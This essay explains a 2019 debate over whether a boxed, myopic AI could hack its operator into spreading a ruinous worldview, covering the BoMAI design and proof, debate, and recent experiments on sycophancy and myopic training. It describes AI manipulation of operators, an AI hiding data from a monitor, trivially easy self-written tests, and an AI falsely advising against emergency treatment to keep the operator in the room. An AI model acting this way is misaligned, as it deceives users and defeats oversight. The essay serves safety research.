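# Beliefs that spread from one AI conversation through society

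## The worry and the 2019 exchange that stated it

An artificial intelligence (AI) might do lasting damage to a society without trying to affect it. This could start in one conversation, where the AI is trying only to please the person it is talking to and does so with a bad idea, put very persuasively. The person believes the idea and repeats it, and some of the listeners repeat it too. In the worst case, the people who run things come to believe it and keep believing it. This worry differs from a familiar one in AI safety (the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm), which is that systems might seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

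Wei Dai and Michael Cohen argued about this route in March 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. Cohen is an AI researcher. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has also contributed for many years to AI safety and to the study of what philosophy is. The two exchanged short, informal comments and did not reach agreement.

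### A sealed room with one operator

The exchange arose from a post called *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, in which Cohen invited criticism of a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve any solvable task, and offered cash prizes for the best comments. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the full design. A computer sits in a sealed room with one person, the operator. The AI acts by displaying text on a screen. The operator types text back and enters a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that scores the AI's latest action. The AI chooses its text to maximize the total reward it expects.

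The operator may leave, but the button that opens the door also ends the episode, the bounded session over which the AI's reward adds up. Any remaining time then earns zero, and nothing the operator does outside can change the total. The AI is myopic, meaning it chooses its actions only for reward within the current episode. Myopia and a locked door together should make it unambitious, with no incentive to bring about any particular state of the outside world, because its total reward is final before the outside world can change. Cohen and his co-authors prove a version of this for the long run, under stated assumptions.

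Suppose an operator in the room wants help with a hard moral question, and nobody can check the answer before the door opens. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the AI then has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. The most convincing answer available might be a whole worldview that leaves the operator moved and grateful. The operator would then reward the AI with a run of 1s, open the door, and go home wanting to tell people about that worldview.

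That wish to tell people is a side effect, a result of the AI's actions that played no part in why the AI chose them. The reward selects outputs that score high on how the text strikes the operator, and this optimisation pressure doesn't extend to what the operator tells a friend the next day. Dai and Cohen agreed on this but disagreed about how reassuring it was.

### The exchange

Dai first objected to Cohen's early draft calling the AI "benign", pointing out that it would hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen accepted that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. By "benign" he meant only that the AI has no goals in the outside world. Dai answered that the hack could still have powerful effects outside the room, and might turn out to be "a virulent memetic virus". A meme, in this sense, is a unit of culture that supposedly copies itself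 from mind to mind and does better or worse according to how well it copies. A virulent one would spread fast and do harm. Dai granted in the same comment that this was much less risky than an AI with goals in the outside world.

Cohen compared a generally intelligent AI to the first nuclear reaction. That reaction produced temperatures unprecedented in the atmosphere, he argued, and people were right to ask whether the air would catch fire. The AI would probably produce unprecedented mental states in people, and it would be right to ask about those too. He asked Dai whether "unprecedentedness" captured the concern. Dai thought his concern was more specific, and pointed to what he had written in another branch of the discussion.

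In that branch the two had been discussing hypnosis. Cohen did not regard a hypnotised operator as a catastrophe, so he thought designers could fix the problem when it came up. They might divide the room in half and have a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with no power except to end the episode. He asked how likely Dai thought it was that hypnosis, or something like it, was the best way for the AI to earn its reward. Dai put the probability above 0.9, provided that the episodes and individual answers were long enough, and added that limiting those lengths could make the system safer. He was more worried that the AI would talk the operator into "some kind of world view" which implied that it deserved generous rewards, or give a series of answers that felt so insightful that the operator kept asking for more. Afterwards the operator might want to spread the worldview,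 even though the AI had not optimised for that.

The only number Dai gave, 0.9, is his probability that some form of mental manipulation would be the best strategy inside the room. He gave no probability for what happens after the operator leaves.

Cohen replied that it was plausible the reward would select for an operator who was in some sense "devoted" to the AI. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world or cause an extinction, and that the AI had no incentive to help the operator acquire the skills to do so. He based this on the general principle that "with optimization pressure, surprising things happen, but without optimization pressure, surprising things don't". He called the principle a default, to hold until someone looked more closely, and said that it made him less concerned but not dismissive. He acknowledged that the design is useful only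 because of its side effects, since the hope is that an AI which satisfies its operators will also produce technological progress outside the room. But he thought something as surprising as extinction was unlikely to be among those side effects if nothing steered towards it. Whether the principle holds up against known cases of unintended harm is a separate question.

Dai replied that Cohen had the wrong catastrophe in mind. Dai meant bad but extremely persuasive ideas that "drastically curtail humanity's potential", not an operator who seizes power or kills everyone. He noted that this too falls under existential risk. The term covers both extinction and any event after which humanity survives but permanently loses most of what it could have achieved. As an example, Dai suggested that a good long-run future might require most of the universe to eventually come under the control of agents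 who have correctly solved a number of moral and philosophical problems. If so, a bad idea that stops people from solving them could destroy almost all of humanity's potential without killing anyone.

He linked to his own post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, for the reasoning behind this. The post opens with the claim that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste the future on an astronomical scale if wrong philosophical ideas guided it. It also gives a reason to think such ideas are hard to dislodge. Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, but philosophers have worked on some of their problems for thousands of years without a final solution. Dai compares the process to a machine that may revise its output at any time, so an observer never knows whether the current answer is final. An operator who gets a persuasive philosophical answer from an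 AI therefore has no quick way to test it, and neither do the operator's friends.

Others have voiced the same fear about the long run in scenarios that involve no sealed room. According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), if humanity develops strong AI without then taking time for a "long reflection" on its values, whatever value systems happen to exist may be amplified and carried into the future. The end of that process is usually called value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be corrected. On this view, the danger of a bad idea depends a good deal on whether it is popular when humanity develops strong AI.

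Cohen then tried to clarify the disagreement by defining an event, X, in which a virulent meme causes "sufficiently many power-brokers to become entrenched with ...", so that humanity does not reach even a satisfactory approximation of what is truly good. He thought history might help in judging how surprising X would be, and mentioned Christianity as a case that he thought fell short of it. He and Dai agreed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably succeed if it set out to bring X about. They still disagreed about the chance of X happening by accident, when the superintelligence is only trying to "get a human in a closed box to love it".

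This framing is useful, but X requires absurd values, while Dai spoke only of bad ideas. One open question in his post is whether insects count morally. A mistaken answer could do great harm over a long enough future, and the people who held it would not look absurd to anyone. So someone could think X very unlikely and still share a fair part of Dai's worry.

### The quarrel over patching

Cohen and his co-authors also disagreed with Dai about what to do after an operator comes out of the room with a strange new conviction. They wanted to tinker until the system worked, because they thought a deceived operator was not an existential danger. Dai thought that tinkering was itself dangerous. Suppose the AI has some number of ways to hack a mind, and a few of them are catastrophic. If the designers switch to a wholly different design after seeing one hacked operator, they risk a catastrophic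 hack from that AI only once, whereas if they keep blocking each hack and rerunning the AI until they get a useful answer, they take that risk many times.

Dai gave no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the effect. If 1 in 100 hacks is catastrophic and each draw is independent, a single run that ends in a hack carries a 1% risk, and fifty rounds of patching carry about 40% (one minus 0.99 to the fiftieth power). Cohen replied that Dai's argument did not seem right to him, and that mind-hacking for reward within the episode still did not strike him as very risky for humanity, given that nothing pushes it in that direction. His objection concerns the share of hacks that are catastrophic, not how the risk accumulates. If that share is one in a million, fifty rounds bring the risk to only about one in 20,000. The discussion had returned to how likely a hack is to be catastrophic by accident,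 and Cohen suggested that other people might weigh in.

Cohen awarded Dai $40 for the point, under the label "A plausible dangerous side-effect", and another $20 for the objection to "benign". The paper's title now uses "unambitious". In a later note on his post, Cohen explained that this was the property he had formally shown, though he still suspected that the AI was benign as well. Dai's November 2025 list of neglected problems in AI safety, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes both intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

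### Five conditions

The comments treat the route from the room to a ruined future more or less as a single leap. It contains at least five separate conditions, and all of them have to hold. (The person talking to the AI is the operator in Cohen's room and a user anywhere else.)

1. The user adopts the belief, and still holds it after the conversation ends.
2. The user passes it on, by actually convincing someone else.
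3. It spreads widely, well beyond the user's own acquaintances.
4. It reaches people with power, enough of them to shape what a society does.
5. It is bad and it lasts, so that later generations cannot correct it.

The probability of the whole is a product:

P(all five) = P(adopted) × P(passed on, if adopted) × P(spreads widely, if passed on) × P(reaches the powerful, if widespread) × P(bad and lasting, if held by the powerful)

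Each factor is conditional on all those to its left. If every step has an even chance, the product is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If every step has one chance in ten, it is 1 in 100,000. These are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how quickly a chain of individually believable steps can become improbable, and how much the product changes when someone revises all the factors in the same direction.

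The "if" in each factor matters more than it may seem. For the middle of the chain, the right number is the rate at which ideas spread widely once they have won a person over in one sitting and then won over somebody else. It could be much higher than the rate for all the ideas people voice, hardly any of which spread widely, since whatever gripped the first person may grip the next. It could also be lower than one would guess. An AI that has spent hours fitting its words to one operator's hopes and blind spots may end up with a worldview that nobody else finds interesting, and a belief whose main practical consequence is that people should rate a certain computer highly doesn't offer much to those who will never encounter it.

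The AI's reward directly encourages adoption but nothing after it, so the dispute is about the remaining factors. Cohen's principle assumes that, without direct encouragement, these stay about as small as they are for ordinary human enthusiasms. Dai is right only if the persuasive power that the AI built up for one listener carries over to later ones.

The product also gives the risk from only one conversation, and a system in use would hold a great many. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per conversation, 100,000 independent conversations would give about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. But the conversations would probably not be independent. If the AI arrives at much the same worldview every time and that worldview does not spread, another thousand users add very little risk. The first few users may be enough to cause a disaster if it does spread.

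## What a proof that an AI has no outside ambitions covers

Cohen is confident about what happens after the door opens partly because of a proof that his design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), eventually becomes unambitious. The proof concerns the AI's incentives and does not rule out the operator leaving with a harmful belief.

### How BoMAI chooses what to write

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions bring reward. It works with a huge collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the operator's replies and rewards depend on what BoMAI has written. Every world-model (ν, the Greek letter nu) starts with some weight. After each reply BoMAI shifts weight towards the models that predicted it well, using Bayes' rule:

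new weight of ν = old weight of ν × (probability ν gave to what happened) ÷ (weighted average of that probability over all models)

At the start of an episode BoMAI picks the one model with the most weight, ν̂, and plans inside it. If the episode has m steps and r_j is the reward at step j, BoMAI follows the policy π (a rule for choosing what to write) that gives the highest expected total:

π* = argmax over π of E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(m−1)], given ν̂ and everything that has happened so far

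The sum ends with the last step of the current episode. BoMAI is myopic because later rewards do not appear in the formula.

A second person, the mentor, takes over for some whole episodes and chooses BoMAI's actions, so that BoMAI can learn from the results. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to call the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained that a human does the exploring because, under the automatic methods he had considered, a curious enough agent would have to "try killing everyone just to check" whether that brought reward.

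Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative versions of it. Its designers hope the same safety features can later be used in practical systems.

### From the causal diagram to the theorem

Cohen and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to show why such an agent would leave the outside world alone. Within an episode, BoMAI's text affects the room, including the operator, and the room determines the replies and rewards. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return. So no path runs from an episode's text out into the world and back to a reward in the same episode.

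The diagram describes the real situation, but BoMAI plans with a learned model, which could be wrong in a dangerous way. Suppose two world-models have predicted every reward so far equally well, but one treats the reward as the number the operator enters and the other as the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. The models agree as long as nobody tampers with the cell, so no amount of ordinary experience would rule the second one out. But an agent planning with the second model would have a reason to influence the outside world, and might try to trick the operator into starting a process there that changes the cell.

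The proposed remedy is to give models of this kind a low starting weight. Each world-model runs on a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. A model needs only a small ℓ if it treats the outside world as frozen during the episode and computes the changes afterwards. A model that tracks outside events while it works out the rewards should need more. The starting weight is therefore proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1. With β at one half, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. A smaller β penalises extra memory more heavily.

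This helps only if the dangerous models need more memory, which the paper assumes. Under its Space Requirements Assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is not "benign" (a technical term explained in the next part of this section) uses more space than the true model of the world. The evidence comes from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test tasks for reinforcement learners. For each of ten tasks, the paper takes the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries and uses the width of its widest layer as a proxy for memory. In the three simplest tasks, which take two to four numbers to describe, the widths were between 8 and 24. In the two most complex, which take 24 numbers, they were 400 and 1,600. This is weak evidence for an assumption about models of the whole world, and the paper does not claim to have settled the matter.

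A commenter on Cohen's post had already found a problem with an earlier version of the assumption, which concerned computing time instead of memory. Predicting the operator's rewards requires predicting the operator's thoughts, and operators think about what they will do after they leave, so simulating the outside world might help predict what happens inside the room. Cohen replied that some of that simulation might be useful but not all of it would be, so a model that simulated less should still be favored. The commenter's objection also applies, at least in part, to the assumption about memory.

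With the assumption in place, the authors prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

as β → 0, P(from some episode onwards, every model that BoMAI chooses is benign) → 1

The proof begins with the result that, from some episode onwards, the chosen model predicts accurately. If the penalty is harsh enough, then with high probability the chosen model also eventually uses no more memory than the true one. By assumption, an accurate model that was not benign would need more memory than that, so the chosen model must be benign. The theorem does not specify when this happens. For the period before then, the paper argues informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

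### What "benign" leaves out

In the theorem, a world-model is benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. This condition does not limit the effects BoMAI's words can have on the world afterwards.

Suppose an operator enters a final reward of 1, opens the door and spends the next ten years preaching what BoMAI wrote. The reward came before the preaching and did not depend on it, so a model that predicts the reward correctly is benign whether the operator preaches or forgets everything. The theorem would therefore still hold if every operator preached what BoMAI wrote.

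The room described in the paper isolates the operator only during the episode. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around each inner box and a Faraday cage to block radio waves. If air leaks into either vacuum, explosives destroy the whole installation. The paper also considers whether an operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, and notes that a typical person stops one every few years. When the episode ends, the doors unlock and the operator leaves, remembering the whole conversation.

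An earlier version of the design included what the comments call a "retrograde amnesia chamber", apparently for the proof. The version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2020 omits it, because a new way of weighting the world-models made it unnecessary. Erasing the operator's memory would prevent them from passing on a persuasive worldview, but also anything useful they had learned, such as a cure for cancer.

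Cohen and colleagues discuss a related problem, blackmail. BoMAI might threaten the operator with damage in the outside world, and it would have no incentive to disable the threat once it had its reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so an operator who feels threatened can go home and do nothing. This is a good answer to threats, but it works less well for a worldview, because an operator who believes in one will want to act on it.

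### Trying again

The paper allows tinkering in response to a deceived operator only because it regards deception as "not a dangerous failure mode". It says that tinkering would not be an answer to a failure that threatened humanity's existence. The theorem cannot show whether deceiving an operator is that kind of failure.

The proposed procedure is sensible for many problems. When a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team goes in to judge the next one. In the following episode, the team asks BoMAI for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. This continues, with the judges improving as they go. In the comments, Cohen gave the example of a cancer researcher who takes a proposal out of the room, tests it, and comes back having learned something even if the proposal was worthless. But a laboratory test can't show that a moral philosophy is mistaken, so the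 operators might never learn that they needed to go back.

Dai's objection to repeated attempts can be put in general terms. If a share c of persuasion routes is catastrophic and each attempt draws one route independently, k attempts carry a risk of 1 − (1 − c)^k. Some invented values:

| Catastrophic share (c) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
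| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Nobody has measured c, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

The formula also assumes that every attempt draws from the same set of routes, but patching removes routes from that set. If there are 100 routes, one of them catastrophic, and the patch after each attempt removes only the route just seen, 50 attempts have a 50% chance of finding the catastrophic one, compared with about 40% under the formula. If each patch instead blocked a whole family of routes, the designers might get a useful system after a handful of attempts.

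A more serious problem is that designers can patch only what they notice. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imaginary AI called Alex whose developers catch some of its misbehaviour and train against it. Each round makes the same strategy harder to detect, until they see no misbehaviour at all. The parallel is limited because Alex eventually seizes control for its own ends, which BoMAI doesn't have. Still, patching could select among persuasion methods in a similar way. If the designers block every method that leaves an operator dazed or obviously obsessed, the remaining methods will leave the operator calm, articulate and convinced, and friends are more likely to listen to someone in that state.

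Dai acknowledged that giving up on a design after one operator is hacked has a drawback, since repeated attempts are also more likely to produce a system with useful answers. The replacement design would have its own catastrophic share, which might be higher.

### Safeguards inside the room

Besides the second operator who could only end the episode, Cohen suggested a monitor who could set all of the episode's rewards to zero on seeing anything suspicious. BoMAI would then have reason to avoid persuasion that looks suspicious, but not persuasion that looks like good advice. Another commenter thought that protecting the operator could backfire. The commenter argued that BoMAI has no reason to try anything harder while it can get full reward by manipulating the operator, but that breaking out of the box might become the easier route if the operator becomes too difficult to manipulate. Cohen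 disagreed because he thought the safety came from BoMAI's lack of outside goals, which depends on a secure box. He accepted that the setup would be unsafe if the box could fail in that way.

BoMAI already has limits of the kind Dai suggested, on the length of its messages and the duration of the episode, but the time limit is there only to make sure the episode ends. Much tighter limits could make a real difference, because it would be hard to convert anyone to a new worldview with a single "yes" or "no". But a research proposal needs pages, and those pages could also contain a worldview. Neither Dai nor Cohen said how tight the limits would have to be.

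Because opening the door ends all rewards, BoMAI has an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Dai imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI earns more reward by answering no, since an operator who leaves for the hospital stops giving rewards. Dai later proposed letting the operator enter one total reward at any time, which would remove the incentive to prolong the stay. Cohen agreed that this was possible.

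They spent longer on debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge decides who wins. The hope is that an intelligent opponent will expose a convincing but false argument. Cohen pointed out that debate alone does not make the AIs unambitious, because either debater could gain by getting the judge to build another AI that takes over and settles the question. Putting both debaters and the judge in a sealed room would solve that problem. He also thought a powerful adversary might make it harder for either AI to win the operator's devotion, although he had not proposed debate for that purpose.

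Dai asked what the judge should do if one debater, about to lose, warns that the other is hacking the judge's mind and that it is dangerous to read any more. Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading and give the debater who raised the alarm a 25% chance of victory. Dai replied that mind-hacking would then be a very good strategy, since a debater caught doing it would still win 75% of the time. Cohen then proposed requiring the accuser to rebut the attack in words. This works only if seeing through a manipulation is easier than carrying one out. Dai compared the judge to software with a security flaw and said that a rebuttal may not help if reading the attack is enough to make it work. He had found no argument in the debate paper that seeing through manipulation is easier, and Cohen had little to add.

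Even if debate works as its inventors hope, it tests only claims that one side has a reason to attack. Two debaters arguing over a cancer treatment could both flatter the judge with the same view of the world, and neither would gain by disputing it.

### What changed in 2021

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) fully specifies how the starting weights depend on each Turing machine's number of internal states, S, as well as its number of memory cells, ℓ, which the earlier paper had left open. The penalty applies to ℓ + log₂ S, because doubling the number of states is worth one extra memory cell. The paper also proves that these weights have finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, which the results about learning from the mentor require. The safety theorem and the passage about deceived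 operators and tinkering are unchanged from the earlier paper.

The new paper also describes two variants intended to produce correct answers instead of just convincing ones. One is the boxed debate, with the added rule that both AIs lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other replaces the operator's reward with a score. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability, p, that it will happen. BoMAI's score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. With natural logarithms, an operator who enters 90% gives BoMAI a score of −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, while one who enters 50% gives it −0.69 either way. BoMAI predicts the record of real outcomes as though its own actions could not affect it, so rigging events would not raise the score it predicts.

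This variant partly addresses Dai's worry, because it rewards BoMAI for leaving the operator with accurate expectations. An operator whom BoMAI had talked into a false theory of cancer would tend to predict badly. But later events can't test moral beliefs, such as whether insects matter morally. An operator could leave the room better at forecasting but with terrible values, and BoMAI would still receive a high reward.

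### Systems without a sealed room

Current chat assistants and AI agents do not meet the proof's conditions. Their users are not in sealed rooms, and an agent that sends messages or runs code can change the outside world during its task. These systems are built on neural networks, with no explicit list of world-models and no memory penalty of the kind the theorem uses. The proof therefore cannot rule out that they have outside ambitions, though this does not show that they do.

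An AI can remember earlier conversations and still be myopic. BoMAI uses the whole history of earlier episodes when it plans a new one, but it stays myopic because the reward it maximizes stops at the end of the episode. For an assistant that remembers its users, much depends on what its developers reward in training. If they score each conversation by a rating that the user gives on the spot, training resembles BoMAI's episodes, although this doesn't guarantee that the trained system will be myopic. If they also reward the assistant when the user comes back the following week, events in the user's life between chats affect the score, and training may favour ways of influencing those events. Open-ended agents resemble BoMAI even less, because their developers usually want them to change something outside the conversation and score them on whether they do.

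In 2019, one commenter expected the owners of a boxed system to have a strong incentive to disable its safeguards and use it continuously in the real world. Cohen answered that people would keep the safeguards if they believed them necessary to prevent human extinction. The makers of today's assistants did not face that choice because they never boxed their systems.

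## Whether harm that nobody aims at is unlikely

The proof does not cover what operators do after they leave the room. For that, Cohen assumes by default that surprising things do not happen unless optimisation pressure pushes towards them. The assumption would also apply to an assistant without a sealed room, as long as nothing in its training rewarded it for what users do later.

### The case for the principle

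Very few beliefs could cause the disaster Dai described. An operator might give full reward for an enormous number of answers, such as a neat proof, a comforting account of a divorce or a flattering theory of history, and hardly any of them would win over the powerful and last for generations. The AI chooses among these answers by expected reward. If reward is unrelated to whether a belief spreads or causes ruin, disastrous beliefs should be as rare among those the AI chooses as among beliefs in general.

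Bayes' rule makes the condition exact. Call a belief ruinous if it would spread worldwide and ruin the future once it left the room. Then:

P(ruinous, if it wins approval) = P(ruinous) × [P(wins approval, if ruinous) ÷ P(wins approval)]

The AI's selection can affect the risk only through the ratio in square brackets. If ruinous beliefs win approval no more often than other beliefs, the ratio is 1, and the risk stays at P(ruinous) however hard the AI optimises. Cohen in effect assumes the ratio is close to 1 until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise.

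In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen argued that the worry comes mostly from the operator's mental state being unprecedented, because nothing selects that state for its effects on the outside world. He compared the worry to the fear that the first nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere, which nobody had designed it to do and which didn't happen. He conceded that nobody could rule out bad side effects without "a complete view of the future".

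The comparison supports him less than it might seem to. Physicists could compare the heat that nuclear reactions in air would release with the heat that the air would lose. Nobody has equations like that for a new worldview, and experience with ordinary arguments may be a poor guide to the ones an AI would find. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on myopic training, gives an example from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Go has a perfect scoring rule. Where the scoring is imperfect, a strategy that no human understands may be a discovery or a bad strategy that the scoring missed, and people can't be relied on to tell which. An operator who leaves the room with a wholly new philosophy can't be relied on to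 tell whether it is a good one either.

*MONA* also contains some of the best recent evidence for Cohen's principle. Its training method scores each step separately and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. *MONA* proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all of them.

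In one experiment, an AI rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the AI learned to get nationality past a monitor by changing its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. Under myopic training with the same rewards, it did not learn this, and it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. In a second experiment, an AI wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under both kinds of training, the AI discovered that it could write tests that were trivially easy to pass, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

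Cohen would predict this, because a cheat that needs coordination across several steps doesn't take hold unless something rewards the coordination. But a persuasive worldview that happens to spread easily needs no second step from the AI, because the operator passes it on. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth, because sycophancy takes only a single reply. They also note that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it won't occur.

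### When the pleasing answer is also the catching one

Most strange mental states would not make anyone want to preach, but Dai was thinking of answers that feel extremely insightful. People who feel they have just understood something important usually want to tell somebody. A sense of urgency could also hold an operator's attention and lead them to warn their friends. If the qualities that win over one person also make them want to share the idea, ruinous beliefs may win approval more often than other beliefs, which would raise the ratio in Bayes' rule above 1.

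Something similar happened with chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists chose them because they were stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. That same stability let them reach the stratosphere intact, where they damaged the ozone layer without anyone intending it. Cohen could fairly reply that industry has sold many thousands of other compounds, very few of which have threatened the whole planet.

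A simple model shows how much a correlation of this kind matters. Give every possible output two scores: A for its appeal in the room, and V for its power to spread harmfully outside. Suppose that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ (the Greek letter rho). Then:

V = ρA + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

Here ε is a separate standard normal draw, the part of V unrelated to appeal. The AI considers a million outputs and shows the operator the one with the highest A. That highest A is about 4.86 on average, so the expected V of the chosen output is 4.86 × ρ. An output counts as dangerous if its V exceeds 4, which happens in about 3 outputs in 100,000.

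| How the AI chooses | Expected V | Chance that V exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| By A, with ρ = −0.3 | −1.5 | about 6 in a billion |
| By A, with ρ = 0 | 0 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| By A, with ρ = 0.1 | 0.5 | about 2 in 10,000 |
| By A, with ρ = 0.3 | 1.5 | about 4 in 1,000 |
| By A, with ρ = 0.5 | 2.4 | about 4 in 100 |
| By V itself | 4.86 | almost certain |

If ρ is zero, Cohen is right, and choosing the most appealing of a million outputs is no more dangerous than choosing one at random. Even at 0.3, an AI that aims only at approval is far safer than one that aims at harm, as Dai granted from the start. But a dangerous output is then more than a hundred times as likely as it would be with no correlation, because some of the pressure on A also pushes towards V, in proportion to ρ.

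Searching more outputs also raises the risk once ρ is above zero. When ρ is 0.3, the best of a thousand outputs is dangerous about 8 times in 10,000, and the best of a billion about once in 100. A more capable AI would therefore be more dangerous by accident, though the risk grows much more slowly than the number of outputs searched.

BoMAI's rewards are capped at 1 per step, which could reduce the pressure. An AI might have no reason to prefer the most moving worldview available over one that is just good enough to earn full reward. Suppose every output with A above 3 earns full reward and the AI picks one of these at random. With ρ at 0.3, the chance of a dangerous output falls from about 4 in 1,000 to about 8 in 10,000. But BoMAI maximises *expected* reward, so it would still prefer an answer that is 99.99% certain to earn full reward over one that is 99.98% certain. A commenter on Cohen's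 post mentioned this kind of preference as a possible way for such a system to fail.

The model also assumes that both scores follow bell curves. Under that assumption, the outputs with the most appeal are seldom the ones with the most harmful spread, unless ρ is close to 1. The table understates the danger if a feeling of revelation drives both scores at the extreme. It could also overstate the danger, because the most appealing output may be one that only its own operator finds interesting. The correlation could then be positive among ordinary ideas and negative among the few that matter here.

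Cohen can't reject all such correlations, because he relies on one himself, between the operator's satisfaction and technological progress outside the room. He has a reason to expect this one, since operators will ask for useful research and reward what looks useful, whereas nobody is likely to ask for a belief that spreads. Dai's reason, that people share what moves them, is a psychological claim that researchers could test.

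Nobody has measured ρ. Researchers could collect many AI answers, record how much each pleased the user who received it, and then track how far each one spread among people who had never seen the conversation. That would reveal something about ordinary answers, but the model depends on answers several standard deviations from the mean, which would be hard to study safely.

### Approval and harm in recent experiments

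V combines how far an idea spreads with how bad it is. Several recent studies are relevant to the second part because they examined whether approval and harm go together.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and that developers use to provide rewards in training. Although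 its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

This is fairly direct evidence that approval in the conversation is correlated with one kind of harm. It is observational, so it doesn't show that the risky content caused the high ratings. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some people may simply want to defer to somebody.

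An experiment can come closer to showing cause. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between competing versions. Training then reinforced the versions the majority preferred. No step rewarded dishonesty, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. Even so, the trained models produced harmful content more often than the originals in 18 of 20 comparisons. Under one of the two training methods, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

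Harm did not always rise with appeal. Llama also became better at winning engagement on social media, but its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same method. In the sales task, one version of Qwen became hardly any more persuasive, yet it misrepresented products more often (1.4% of the time, up from 0.9%). Overall, the results seem to fit best with a modest positive correlation between appeal and harm that varies with the model and the task. One limitation is that the audience was simulated, although human participants did prefer the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 choices. Neither study measured whether the harmful messages would spread further than the others.

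Cohen could accept all of this, because he offered his principle as a default to use "before we look closer". People have now looked closer at sycophancy, and *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, describes it as a predictable failure. If raters reward affirmation, models learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing. People can predict this by-product from the reward, so it is no longer surprising in Cohen's sense and does not count against his principle.

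Some by-products are harder to foresee. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can acquire a habit of agreeing with users from training data that looks neutral. The training method compares preferred and rejected answers, and the habit comes from the "teacher" models that helped make the data. The researchers had not removed every trace of the behaviour from the data, which may help explain the result. Still, the finding suggests that a developer could check what a training set appears to reward and miss this kind of side effect.

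### Strong search without an agent

A broader objection to Cohen is that strong optimisation is dangerous even when nothing in the system has goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes this argument with a story about a character who has built a language model with no wants, memory or plans. The character asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and its first answer is to buy them online. Asked for a better way, the model outputs a short program that would call the model repeatedly for ideas, have it write code for each idea, and run all the code.

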